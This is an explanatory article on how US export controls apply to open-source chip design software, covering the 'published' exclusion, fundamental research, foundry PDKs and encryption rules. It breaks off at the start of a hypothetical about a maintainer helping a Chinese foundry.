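# Export-control status of publicly available open-source chip design software

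## What is chip design software, and how do US export controls reach it?

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software engineers use to design, simulate and check computer chips. A large chip holds billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so in practice nobody designs one without EDA. Three companies sell most commercial EDA software. There is also a smaller body of open-source EDA software, which anyone can download, read, change and share.

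The United States restricts exports of chip technology, especially to China, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Chip design software, known as EDA, appears in the regulations as ECAD (electronic computer-aided design). A commercial tool and an open-source tool can do the same job on the same circuit but have quite different legal status. Understanding why requires some knowledge of the software and the order in which the regulations apply.

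### From a few lines of code to a layout

An engineer can describe a very small circuit, such as a counter that goes up by one at each clock tick and returns to zero after 15, in perhaps five lines of a language such as Verilog. This register-transfer level (RTL) description specifies which values the circuit stores and how they change, but not its transistors or wires. The engineer first simulates the circuit to check that 0 follows 15. The RTL-to-GDSII flow then turns the description into a drawing that a factory can work from, stored in the GDSII file format.

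1. Synthesis works out which logic gates would behave as the text describes and picks them from a library of ready-made cells. The counter becomes four flip-flops (cells that store one bit each) and a handful of gates that do the adding. The output is a netlist, a list of cells and the connections between them.
2. Placement gives every cell a position on the chip's surface and tries to keep connected cells close together.
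3. Clock-tree synthesis builds the branching wires that carry the clock signal. All four flip-flops have to receive the tick at almost the same moment, or the counter may store a half-updated number. With four this is trivial; a big processor has millions.
4. Routing draws the metal wires that join the cells, over several layers, without letting unrelated wires touch or run too close.
5. Checking confirms that the drawing obeys the factory's geometric rules, that it still matches the netlist, and that signals arrive within one clock period. If something fails, the engineer goes back a step or two. If everything passes, the GDSII file goes to the factory, a moment the industry calls tapeout.

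Real chip design projects are more complicated. In *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma*, Kleinhans (2022) counts more than 40 steps, and design companies regularly mix tools from several suppliers.

Most of the design flow depends on information that only the manufacturer has. A design always targets one manufacturing process at one foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry provides the information about that process in a process design kit (PDK), which contains design rules, electrical models and data on the available cells. The counter's Verilog is the same for any foundry, but every step from synthesis onward uses the PDK. Synthesis uses the speed of each cell, placement uses the cell's dimensions, routing uses the permitted widths and spacings of wires, and checking uses the full set of design rules. Moving the counter to another foundry means running the flow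 again with another PDK.

Foundries typically release PDKs only under non-disclosure agreements, as Kleinhans notes. Google, the US foundry SkyWater and the design platform Efabless departed from that in 2020 with an open PDK for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, and an open kit for a 180-nanometre GlobalFoundries process followed in 2022. Both are old processes. (The nanometre figure names a generation of manufacturing, or "node"; smaller is newer.)

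Transistor design also changes from one generation to the next. A transistor is a switch in which current runs through a channel of silicon, and the voltage on an adjacent electrode, the gate, turns the current on or off. In older designs the gate lay flat on top of the channel. As channels shrank, more current leaked through when the switch was off, so from about 2011 manufacturers made the channel a thin upright fin and wrapped the gate over three of its sides. In a gate-all-around transistor (GAAFET), the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets or wires, and the gate surrounds each one completely. This gives the gate more control over the current and reduces leakage at a given size. Samsung began producing GAAFETs in 2022 at its 3-nanometre node, and TSMC, the largest foundry, followed at 2 nanometres in late 2025. For chip designers, the change mainly means using a new PDK and tools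 that can handle it. Since October 2022 the US control list has had a separate entry, 3D006, for software specially designed to develop chips with GAAFETs.

### Who makes the tools

According to Kleinhans (2022), Synopsys, Cadence Design Systems and Siemens EDA took more than 75 percent of global EDA revenue, and only those three covered the entire design flow for every type of chip. Siemens EDA is the former Mentor Graphics, an American firm that the German group Siemens bought in 2017. The EDA market is small, although the whole chip industry depends on it. It brought in about $13 billion in 2021, including pre-designed circuit blocks, while manufacturing equipment and contract manufacturing each brought in more than $100 billion.

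Customers get these tools under restrictive contracts. Andrew Kahng, a professor at UC San Diego who leads one of the main open projects, lists the standard terms in *A Mixed Open-Source and Proprietary EDA Commons for Education and Prototyping* (2022): no reverse engineering, no benchmarking, confidential documentation, and a duty to comply with export controls. He uses "open-source EDA" only for code that its developers release publicly under a recognised open-source licence. Such a licence generally lets anyone use the code for any purpose, modify it and redistribute it, so code that a university posts "for research purposes only" does not qualify.

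Four open tools come up most often:

- Yosys does synthesis. Claire Wolf started it around 2012 as a student in Vienna, and the company YosysHQ now develops it and sells commercial versions.
- OpenROAD does placement, clock tree and routing. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it, and UC San Diego leads the work.
- Verilator does simulation, by translating RTL into a fast C++ program. It began in 1994 inside the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation; Wilson Snyder has long maintained it, with contributions from volunteers and companies.
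- KLayout displays and edits layouts and checks them against design rules. Matthias Köfferlein wrote it in Germany, largely as a private project.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched its design programmes in 2017 to cut the time and complexity of designing a modern chip. Kleinhans links them to the department's worry about its long-term ability to design its own chips. Open tools still trail commercial ones at advanced nodes.

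### The questions an exporter has to answer

BIS's *Part 732*, a chapter of the EAR written as a guide for exporters, sets out 29 steps. For software they boil down to five questions, which the exporter takes in this order:

1. Is the item subject to the EAR?
2. What is its classification on the control list?
3. Where is it going?
4. Who will receive it?
5. What will they do with it?

If the answer to the question about scope is "no", the other four questions are irrelevant. BIS's *Part 734*, which covers scope, states that if neither the item nor the activity is subject to the EAR, "you do not have any obligations under the EAR". Exporters check whether software is publicly available at step 2 of the 29 steps, before they classify it at step 7.

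The scope is initially very wide. It covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, foreign products with more than a set share of controlled US content, and some foreign products made using US technology or software. Ownership does not matter, so Siemens EDA's American-developed tools are in scope even though its parent company is German. Software written abroad can also be in scope, since on a plain reading a copy of KLayout on a server in California is an item in the United States. BIS then excludes several classes of software and information, including published software, which is software available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination.

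Being subject to the EAR does not mean that an export needs a licence. It only means that the remaining questions apply.

The Commerce Control List gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3D991, for example, the 3 stands for electronics, the D for software, and 991 for the particular entry. For each number, the eCFR, the official online text of federal regulations, describes the items and lists the reasons for control (national security, regional stability, anti-terrorism and so on) and any licence exceptions. Items that are subject to the EAR but fit no entry are labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence. Exporters classify their own products and can ask BIS to do it for them, though BIS warns that classifying a product does not mean it has found the product to be subject to the EAR.

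For most entries, the exporter next checks the destination against the reason for control on the Country Chart, a grid of countries and reasons. An X in the destination's cell for that reason means the export needs a licence unless an exception applies.

US export controls cover three kinds of transfer. An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including a download. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. A deemed export is the release, inside the United States, of technology or source code to a foreign national who is not a permanent resident. BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Releasing object code, the compiled program, is not a deemed export. A foreign engineer at a US design software company can therefore run the finished tool without a deemed export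 taking place, but giving that engineer access to its source code can be one. McLellan (2021), in *ESD Alliance Webinar on Export Control with Cadence's Larry Disenhof*, points out that a company may even need a licence to show a programmer source code that the programmer wrote.

Whether an item needs a licence can also depend on whether its recipient is on a list of named parties. The best known is the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive items subject to the EAR without a licence. For many of them, the requirement covers every such item. BIS added Huawei in 2019, and from then on an American tool that needed no licence for other Chinese chip designers needed one for Huawei. According to McLellan, the list grew from 196 pages in March 2016 to 434 by January 2021. In September 2025, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*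 extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS then suspended that rule, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to 10 January 2027.

Finally, an item that could otherwise go to a given country and customer may still need a licence if the exporter knows that the customer will use it for a listed purpose. The traditional listed purposes are nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, but the list now also includes some chip work. ESD Alliance (2026), the trade group of the design software companies, tells members that design software needs a licence when the exporter knows it will be used to design an advanced-node chip for production in China.

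If these questions show that a licence is required, the exporter can apply to BIS for one or, if the transaction meets the conditions, use a licence exception. A licence is BIS's permission for a proposed transaction, which the agency can grant, limit or refuse. A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations that requires no application. Exceptions mostly apply to requirements based on the control list and the Country Chart, and are generally not available for prohibited customers and uses.

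### The ordinary classification, 3D991

Most commercial chip design software falls under 3D991, although the entry does not mention EDA. The entry covers software specially designed to develop, produce or use certain lower-level electronic devices and equipment. Larry Disenhof, a Cadence export specialist who chaired the industry's export committee, said in the 2021 webinar that the Commerce Department had classified chip design tools there for every step up to tapeout. The industry had asked the department to add EDA to the entry's text. According to McLellan's summary, design software had by then been under low-level control for about 30 years.

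The only reason for control under 3D991 is anti-terrorism. In 2021 that barred sales to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea, but the control does not apply to China. Neighboring entries such as 3D001 and 3D003 are stricter because they carry national security controls. 3D001 includes software specially designed to develop the most powerful AI chips, and 3D003 covers software specially designed to work out mask patterns for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits. The industry understands that a general-purpose routing tool that works for any chip at any node was not specially designed for one of these purposes, and so it stayed in 3D991.

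In a hypothetical sale in early 2021, Cadence, in California, supplies a placement and routing tool to a Shanghai company that designs television chips. The tool is proprietary and of US origin, so it is subject to the EAR. Its ECCN is 3D991, and the Country Chart shows no licence requirement for China. Cadence checks that the buyer is not on the Entity List, has no military customers that would trigger the separate rule on military end users, and does no weapons work. It then ships the tool without applying for a licence.

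Much of the Chinese market worked this way. Kleinhans puts 2021 sales in China at about $660 million for Synopsys and $378 million for Cadence. Quarterly revenue there had roughly tripled in five years, and the three big suppliers held an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the market. Although 3D991 is a light classification, it is among the entries that can trigger the foreign direct product rules, which bring some foreign-made chips under US jurisdiction because American software was used to create them. The US government has also added restrictions since 2022. The latest is an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it addresses remote access to advanced chips and the design and fabrication of advanced-node semiconductors.

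Now suppose that the Shanghai company downloads OpenROAD instead. The developers post the complete source code on a public website, under a licence that allows anyone to copy and redistribute it. BIS has issued no known ruling on OpenROAD or any other open chip design tool, so what follows is an interpretation of the rules. On this interpretation, the code is not subject to the EAR, because it is published and belongs to neither of the categories that stay subject to the EAR after publication (certain encryption software and certain files for making firearms). Nobody therefore has to find its ECCN, consult the Country Chart or screen the company against the Entity List. A stricter classification would not change this, because an ECCN has legal effect only for items that are subject to the EAR. Americans still may not support weapons proliferation or certain military-intelligence work abroad,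 even with public software.

People in the industry read the rules the same way before the 2022 controls. At the 2021 webinar, someone asked Disenhof whether open-source EDA made a difference. According to McLellan, Disenhof answered that the agencies were "not happy" about DARPA's open tools because open source would not be controlled technology.

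## Why does published source code fall outside the US regulations?

Section 734.3(b)(3) of the EAR excludes "published" information and software from the regulations' otherwise very wide scope, and section 734.7 defines "published". Section 734.3(b)(3) also excludes the results of fundamental research and the content of university catalogue courses and patents.

BIS describes excluded items as "outside the regulatory jurisdiction of the EAR", so published code needs neither a licence nor a licence exception, whatever its ECCN, destination or recipient. Even if a program matched the wording of 3D006 exactly, its developers could post it for anyone to download, provided the posting met the definition of "published" in section 734.7.

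BIS has long treated making software available for download outside the United States as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Without the exclusion, a professor in San Diego who put a routing tool on a public website would have a serious legal problem, because she would be exporting it to every country and every company on the Entity List.

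### What "published" means

The present definition of "published" dates from BIS's 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. Under section 734.7(a), unclassified technology or software is published when it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further ..." (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*).

*Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations: Frequently Asked Questions* (BIS, 2016) defines "unclassified" information as information that the government has not classified under Executive Order 13526, the presidential order on national security secrets, or a comparable order. The term has nothing to do with ECCNs, so a tool with a very strict ECCN can still be unclassified. DARPA's funding of OpenROAD does not make the code classified.

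"Made available to the public" concerns who can get a copy. According to one of the BIS answers, a doctoral thesis on controlled technology that has never had general distribution is published if readers can readily find it in the university library, but not if the only copy is somewhere else in the institution. A repository that only one laboratory's members can open is like a thesis kept outside the library. Access can still involve some formalities, since a library with doors and guards to prevent theft can be open to the public.

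The phrase "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" concerns whether recipients may share the software with others. A commercial routing tool can remain unpublished even when thousands of engineers have copies, because their employers have agreed to keep it confidential. OpenROAD users have made no such agreement and can give the code to anyone.

The definition then gives five routes to publication, introduced by "such as", so they are examples and other routes are possible:

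- subscriptions that any individual can obtain or purchase
- libraries and other collections open to the public
- unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or similar event that the interested public can attend
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on websites available to the public
- submission to co-authors, journal editors, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention that the material will become public if accepted.

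A public repository fits the fourth route. The fifth could help an author who sends code to a conference's reviewers before releasing it, although the text names algorithms and datasets but not source code.

When BIS proposed the revised definition of "published", some commenters objected that it was too broad. One called internet posting a "loophole" because the website might be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time for the posting to stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse. A third noted that a company could apparently end the control on a technology simply by publishing it. BIS answered that technology or software published as described in section 734.7 is not subject to the EAR, and it adopted the definition without a minimum audience or duration.

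Publishing does not need a licence either. The regulations do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question", as BIS told a scientist who wanted to send a paper to a foreign journal. On a plain reading, the same applies to uploading source code to a public site.

The EAR's definition of "published" does not address material posted by someone other than its owner. BIS conceded this in 2016 and pointed to other laws. If a thief put a commercial tool's source code online, trade-secret and copyright law would certainly apply, but it would be arguable whether the code had become "published" under the EAR. Open-source projects largely avoid this problem because the people who release the code have the right to do so.

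Where BIS has explained why it does not control public material, its reason is practical. Its answer on patents says that anyone can take the information from the public record and pass it on, so export controls cannot restrict access to it. The same reasoning applies to a public repository, since people in dozens of countries can copy it within a day.

### Did the November 2026 rule change the definition?

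The wording above was in force on 17 August 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and amended ten parts of the EAR, including part 734.

Its summary describes four changes. Data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries face a new licence requirement. Advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chip factories and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that a customer's design falls outside the strictest controls. BIS also formally repealed most of the *AI Diffusion Rule*, a January 2025 worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that it had never enforced.

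None of these concerns published software. Part 734 is probably on the list because of the repeal, since the *AI Diffusion Rule* had rewritten some of the foreign direct product rules in section 734.9. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of one of those rules, which covers advanced computing items. It reports no change to section 734.7, so the August definition appears to still apply in December.

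### Do open-source licences restrict dissemination?

Every open-source licence has conditions, and conditions on sharing can look like restrictions on dissemination. No known BIS ruling addresses whether the common licences satisfy section 734.7. In the nearest official statement, the 2016 rule, BIS wrote that copyright protections are not "restrictions" for this purpose, and it repeated this in its answers to exporters.

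Open-source licences work through copyright. A programmer normally has copyright in the code they write, and other people need permission to copy it. The licence gives everyone that permission on certain terms. Someone who breaks the terms loses the permission and may be infringing the copyright.

The BSD licence, which covers OpenROAD, mainly requires people who redistribute the code to keep the copyright notice and the disclaimer of liability. The Apache licence adds a few duties, such as marking changed files, and withdraws its patent permission from anyone who sues over patents in the software. The GPL, which covers KLayout, also requires anyone who distributes a compiled copy to make the source code available, and modified versions must carry the same licence.

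Of the three licences, the GPL is the closest to a hard case because it limits how a company can redistribute the program. A firm that ships an improved KLayout must make the source of its improvements available to its customers. But the GPL does not limit who can receive the code, and it prevents later distributors from adding restrictions of their own. It would be odd to treat a duty to share the source as a restriction on dissemination, so the better reading is that all three licences meet the test.

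Code that a university posts "for research purposes only" is harder to classify. It is not open source in Kahng's sense, but section 734.7 does not use that term. The code could still count as published under that section, because limiting how people use a program is different from limiting whether they can give it to others. If the terms also forbid redistribution, the university could argue that they only repeat copyright law. BIS has not explained where copyright protection stops and a contractual restriction begins. Code supplied under a confidentiality agreement, as in commercial EDA contracts, clearly does not count as published.

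### Registration pages, click-through terms and excluded users

A project may ask people to create an account before they download. If anyone can create one, this looks much like the first route in the definition, a subscription open to any individual who wants one. An official answer in the 2011 edition of the regulations supports this reading. It covered electronic bulletin boards, the forerunners of today's download sites, and BIS treated material on them as publicly available where any subscriber in a given community could join.

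Source code is harder to treat as published if someone reviews requests for access and refuses some of them. BIS allows conference organisers to choose attendees by scientific or technical competence when places are limited, but a website doesn't have limited places. A developer who approved only customers, or only residents of friendly countries, would have trouble showing that the software was available to the public.

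Whether software behind a click-through agreement counts as published depends more on the agreement's terms than on the click. An "I accept" button under the BSD licence adds nothing to the licence's terms. An agreement not to pass the software on would take it outside the definition of "published", however many people accepted.

Bans on particular users have an awkward result. Suppose a cautious American project adds a term that forbids giving the code to companies on the Entity List. That is a restriction on further dissemination, on the ordinary meaning of the words. The code would then probably no longer qualify as published, and the project would have to deal with the very rules it was trying to respect: classification, destination and customer screening. A project that wants to remain outside the EAR does better to leave such terms out. (A notice that merely reminds users to obey the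 law is less of a worry, because it adds no restriction of its own.)

### Does the price matter?

Under the old definition, software counted as published when it was available for general distribution either free or at a price no higher than the cost of reproducing and distributing it. *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from COGR, an association of American research universities, reproduces this definition.

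In the old official answers, BIS allowed that cost to include overheads and a normal profit on copying and distribution, but not the recovery of development costs. One consultancy asked about its manuals on designing and building chip factories. Each manual cost about $500 to publish and sold for about $15,000, so its export was subject to the EAR. A commercial EDA tool priced to recover years of development costs would have failed the same test, whatever its contract allowed.

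BIS dropped the price test from the definition of "published" in 2016, and the new text refers to people who wish to "obtain or purchase" published information. On a plain reading, software can therefore count as published even if the developer charges for it, provided anyone can buy it and buyers can pass it on.

It is not entirely clear that price no longer matters. BIS described the new definition as simpler in structure but unchanged in scope, which is hard to reconcile with the removal of an entire test. Its answers to exporters also still require fees for conferences and factory tours to be reasonably related to cost. A lawyer advising on a $100,000 download might want to ask BIS first. OpenROAD, Yosys, Verilator and KLayout are free of charge, so they would qualify under either definition.

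### University tools before release

Many open EDA tools begin as unpublished research code that only people within the university can see. Letting a foreign graduate student in California read that code could be a deemed export. Section 734.8 contains a separate exclusion for code at this stage.

The fundamental research exclusion covers technology or software that arises during, or results from, fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly in the field, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

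BIS's 2015 proposal mentioned only "technology" in this section of the regulations. Thirty-two commenters objected, arguing that researchers can write their findings in a computer language as well as in a natural one. BIS agreed and added "software" throughout the final text.

The exclusion depends mainly on freedom to publish. A sponsor may review the work before publication to protect patent rights, if this causes only a temporary delay, or to make sure that the researchers do not reveal the sponsor's confidential information. If the sponsor can also keep the new results as trade secrets, the exclusion no longer applies. A program also becomes subject to the EAR once the university decides to keep it proprietary. BIS says this decision is not retroactive, so it may create a licence requirement for later copies but not for those already sent abroad.

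Government funding, such as DARPA's for OpenROAD, does not disqualify a project. But if a research contract contains specific national security controls, such as a right for the agency to block publication or a limit on foreign participants, the results qualify only when the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish. A general reminder of export laws in the contract does not count as a specific control.

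BIS presumes that research at accredited American universities is fundamental, though the facts can rebut the presumption. Company research can also qualify. A confidential PDK that a foundry lends to a laboratory is not excluded from the regulations just because the laboratory uses it for fundamental research. Physical results also remain subject to the regulations, so section 734.8 can exclude a new placement program but not the test chip that the team makes with it.

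Teaching has its own exclusion. In BIS's example, a professor who teaches a graduate course on the design and manufacture of very high-speed integrated circuits needs no licence to teach foreign students, even when the lecture includes unpublished results from the professor's laboratory.

### Guidance on open source, in the US and elsewhere

None of the BIS answers quoted above mentions open-source licences by name. The most direct guidance comes from the Linux Foundation, the American non-profit that supports Linux and many other shared projects. Its article *The EAR and Open Source Software*, first issued in July 2020 and since revised, takes the view that open source is "published". It applies this view to public source code, compiled programs, specifications and hardware design files. The last category would include an open processor written in Verilog.

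The Linux Foundation has an interest in this conclusion, and its guidance does not bind BIS. But the guidance follows the regulation closely, and official sources support parts of it. In the old answers, BIS said that if a program's source code is publicly available, the machine-readable code compiled from it is too. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, likewise counts material available to the general public online as published. The foundation notes that projects with non-standard cryptography require an extra step, and it warns that sanctions and other laws can restrict collaboration even where the EAR do not.

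Other countries use almost the same test under a different name. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states with common export control lists, has a General Software Note that exempts software "in the public domain" from control. Here the phrase means software made available without restrictions on its further dissemination, not software that nobody owns, as in copyright law. Under the definition's express terms, copyright restrictions do not count. BIS described its own 2016 wording as substantially the same as Wassenaar's.

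The EU's dual-use list contains the same note and definition, and the UK kept them in its list after leaving the EU. KLayout's German developer can therefore rely on much the same exclusion as an American project can. The US exclusion removes published software from the regulations altogether, whereas the European and British notes are part of the control lists and appear to release software only from the listed entries. Exporters in the EU or UK may therefore still have to consider separate controls on military or weapons uses.

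### An engineer at a listed company clones OpenROAD

An engineer in Shenzhen who works for a chip company on the Entity List might clone the public OpenROAD repository, which would copy the source code and its history to a computer in China.

The code was on a server in the United States, so it would ordinarily be subject to the EAR under section 734.3(a), and the download would be an export. However, the exclusion for published software applies because the code is unclassified, anyone can download it from a public website, and the BSD licence lets every recipient pass it on. The source files contain no firearm designs and are assumed to contain none of the encryption code that stays controlled after publication. The software is therefore not subject to the EAR.

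Published source code falls outside the regulations even if the engineer's employer is on the Entity List, so the OpenROAD team does not need to find out who the engineer is. The same is true if the employer is a subsidiary that the suspended affiliates rule would cover. The engineer can compile the program and send it to a colleague at another listed company.

Huawei's listing in 2019 had a similar split effect. According to inno3's *Articulation of export control regulations (FR/EU/USA/CH)*, Huawei lost Google's official support for Android services on new phones, but the decision did not apply to the open-source layer, which Huawei kept using in its own mobile operating system.

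If the engineer asked Cadence for its commercial routing tool instead, Cadence would need a licence to provide it. And if an OpenROAD developer answered a question by emailing an unreleased module that the team had decided to keep private, the public repository would not put that module outside the regulations, because only material the public can get counts as published.

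## Which parts of an open project can still be controlled?

The engineer in Shenzhen could clone OpenROAD because the exclusion covers publicly available code. The ordinary export rules still apply to the rest of the project, such as its private branches, files a foundry has shared with it, what its developers explain on support calls, and the developers themselves.

Whether code has been published often makes little practical difference, because most unpublished design software would fall under 3D991, which requires no licence for an ordinary Chinese customer. It matters when the recipient is on the Entity List, when the software will help design or make advanced chips in China, or when the code fits a stricter entry, as a private module for gate-all-around chips might.

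### Private branches and add-ons

Suppose a small American team publishes a routing tool under the BSD licence and develops the next version in a private repository. The private version is subject to the EAR even if it differs by only a few hundred lines from the public one, which is not. Giving a contractor in Shanghai access to the private branch is an export. Showing its source code to a Chinese engineer in California who is not a permanent resident is a deemed export. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also requires anyone who shares a password, knowing that this will release software without a required authorisation, to have the authorisation needed to send the software itself.

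Planning to publish a branch later does not by itself take it outside the EAR. A university team can often rely on the exclusion for fundamental research. A company developer who expects to release the code next month has a weaker case, unless the work is research whose results the company ordinarily publishes.

An open-source licence is not always enough to make software "published". If the team adapts KLayout for one customer and delivers the new version under the GPL, the customer may pass it on to anyone. But the new version is not "published" until somebody posts it, because the public has no way to get a copy before then.

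Proprietary add-ons are the simplest case. If the team sells a closed timing analyser that plugs into the free router, the analyser is subject to the EAR even though the router is not. A licence key has the same classification as the software it unlocks. If a customer is added to the Entity List after buying the analyser, the team needs an export licence to send a renewal key, even if it needed none for the original sale.

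An add-on that a foreign company writes and sells abroad may be outside the EAR. For China, the usual test is whether controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of the add-on's value. Published American code probably does not count towards that share. BIS says this about qualifying public encryption source code, and counting other code that is not subject to the EAR would be strange.

### Foundry data

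The router needs a process design kit (PDK), which the foundry usually supplies under a non-disclosure agreement. A Taiwanese foundry's kit becomes subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) when a copy is stored on a server in California, because the EAR cover everything in the United States. The project's own files can also contain the foundry's confidential information, for example when a configuration script includes wire spacings copied from the kit, regardless of who wrote the script.

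BIS's 2016 answers cover a similar case in which a company wanted to share proprietary information with a university group that included a Chinese researcher. The EAR would not apply if the company let the university publish the information freely, but if the parties had agreed to prohibit publication, the company had to find out whether it needed a licence before sharing anything. A foundry's non-disclosure agreement normally prohibits publication, so a project that works with confidential kits needs to know who can open the files, a problem the open SkyWater kit avoids.

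### Support calls and training

The EAR also cover "technology", which roughly means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. People can release it by talking about it or by letting someone see it on a screen.

Much of the help developers give on a support call raises no export-control problem. If a user asks why the router fails on a crowded part of the chip and a developer points to a setting in the public manual, the information is already published. But if the developer also explains an unpublished method for tuning the router to a particular 5-nanometre process, that may well be a release of technology, and it may also breach the foundry's agreement.

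A licence exception described in the eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* covers routine support for lawfully exported software. It allows the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair the software, training limited to those subjects, and bug fixes that add no new functions. It does not cover technology for development or production.

The exception suits commercial tools better than open ones. It refers to software exported under a licence, under a licence exception or as "NLR" (no licence required), and published software needs none of these labels. It is therefore unclear whether support for a published program qualifies. Even if it does, exceptions are generally unavailable for listed companies.

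Developers can usually avoid licensing questions by giving technical help in public. An explanation posted in an open issue tracker is available to everyone, so on a plain reading the EAR do not cover it, even if the person who asked works for a company on the Entity List. Giving the same explanation in a private call can require a licence.

Similarly, BIS considers a company's proprietary training course "most likely subject to the EAR". It accepts that a course might count as an open seminar if all interested and technically qualified people can attend, the fee is reasonably related to the cost of holding it, and attendees are free to take notes.

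### Who can publish, and what happens after a leak?

At its June 2026 webinar, the ESD Alliance listed "posting non-public data on the internet" as one way a deemed export can occur. This seems to conflict with BIS's view that the EAR do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public.

The two statements are compatible, because not everything on the internet is public. A file on a customer portal or a shared drive can reach foreign readers while remaining unavailable to everyone else, and a file posted under confidentiality terms is still restricted. Posting in those places can be a controlled release. When the owner puts the same file on an open website with no limits on sharing, the posting publishes it. (Some encryption software is an exception.)

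Law outside the EAR determines who in an organisation may decide to publish something. A company normally owns the code its employees write for it, so an engineer may need permission to release it. Volunteers usually own their contributions and license them to everyone on the project's terms.

BIS's answers on unauthorised publication seem to conflict. A scientist who presents a paper at an open conference may export it "even if the release of the paper violates any agreements" with a government sponsor, though the sponsor can still enforce the agreement. BIS also says in the same document that results of government-funded research become subject to the EAR if researchers communicate them in breach of a required security review. BIS does not say so explicitly, but the second answer probably concerns only the fundamental research exclusion, so results could lose that exclusion and still count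 as published.

Leaked commercial code raises the same problem more sharply. Suppose a thief posts the full source code of a commercial routing tool and thousands of people copy it. The wording of section 734.7 somewhat supports the view that the leaked version is published, because the public can get it, copyright is not a "restriction", and the definition does not mention ownership. BIS acknowledged the gap on ownership in 2016 but left it to other laws.

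The opposite view is that software has not been made available "without restrictions" if its owner never lifted them. This view also avoids the absurd result that a thief could end US control over any program by uploading it, and that the vendor could then send the leaked version to a listed company without a licence. BIS would probably resist treating a leak as publication, whatever the wording suggests. There is no known ruling either way, so a leak is not a safe basis for treating software as outside the EAR.

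An open project that merged the stolen code would have a more immediate problem, since it cannot license code that belongs to somebody else.

### The encryption exception

Section 734.7(b) keeps some encryption software subject to the EAR after publication. According to BIS's *Encryption items*, this is because the government controls the software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information" and not for any informational value. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, but the same code in electronic form has to meet extra conditions.

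These conditions are light for open-source projects. Section 742.15(b) takes publicly available encryption source code outside the EAR, provided the project gives notice if the code uses "non-standard cryptography". The Linux Foundation reads the rule the same way and says the notice is sent by email. Cryptography counts as standard if a recognised standards body has adopted it or it is otherwise published, but a secret, home-made cipher would need the notice.

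The project gives notice by emailing the code's internet location or a copy of the code to BIS and a second government address. If it sends the location, it has to write again only when the location changes, but if it sends a copy, it has to send a new one whenever it changes the cryptographic functions. Compiled programs are also outside the EAR when their source code meets the conditions.

The encryption exception applies only to software classified under 5D002, which broadly covers programs that use strong cryptography to keep data confidential. Most chip design tools have little to do with encryption, and the exception doesn't cover a chip-routing tool with no cryptographic functions. However, ESD Alliance warns that software that merely "uses or calls on" encryption is likely to face the encryption controls if it is subject to the EAR. That could include a tool that calls a standard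 library to download files securely.

The most likely trigger specific to EDA is the handling of protected design blocks. Companies that sell ready-made circuits often don't want customers to read the source, and IEEE 1735 is a standard for encrypting it:

1. The seller encrypts the circuit's source with a random key.
2. The seller encrypts that key separately for each design tool it trusts, using the tool's public key.
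3. The tool uses its own private key to recover the random key, then decrypts the circuit in memory without showing it to the user.

An open tool has trouble decrypting protected sections of a design, because anyone who can read the whole program can find its private key. Verilator, for example, warns about these sections and otherwise largely ignores their contents. A tool should not count as encryption software just because it recognises that a block is encrypted or reads the unencrypted labels around it.

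A tool that decrypts the block is harder to classify. It uses strong cryptography on confidential data, which suggests 5D002, but that entry excludes cryptography for digital rights management, and protecting a licensed circuit looks similar. No known BIS ruling settles the question for IEEE 1735.

Whether an implementation of IEEE 1735 belongs in 5D002 hardly matters if its source code is fully public. IEEE 1735 uses standard algorithms, so the public code would be outside the EAR without any notice. The classification matters if the project ships the decryption module only as a compiled program to keep the private key secret. The module's source is then not public, so if the module belongs in 5D002, it remains subject to the EAR even if anyone can download it for free. The project might be able to use the licence exception that covers most encryption products, but it would have to check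 the conditions.

### Helping a Chinese chip factory

Section 744.6 controls what people do, so it can apply even when the item involved is not subject to the EAR. It covers "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone in the United States.

Paragraph (c)(2) of the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* matters most for chips. It requires a US person to have a licence to send or service an item not subject to the EAR if they know that certain factories will use it to develop or produce chips. The factory must be in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, belong to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places, and produce advanced-node chips. A US person also needs a licence to facilitate such a shipment.

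The licence requirement still applies to a person who knows that the factory makes chips but not what kind, if the item would fit one of the control list's entries for chip software. An ordinary routing tool would probably fit one of those entries, 3D991.

Paragraph (d)(1)(ii) protects open-source work by excluding from paragraph (c)(2) information and software that would qualify as published or as the result of fundamental research.

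Suppose an American who maintains the router lives in Munich, and a Chinese foundry with an advanced-node factory asks for help in adapting it.

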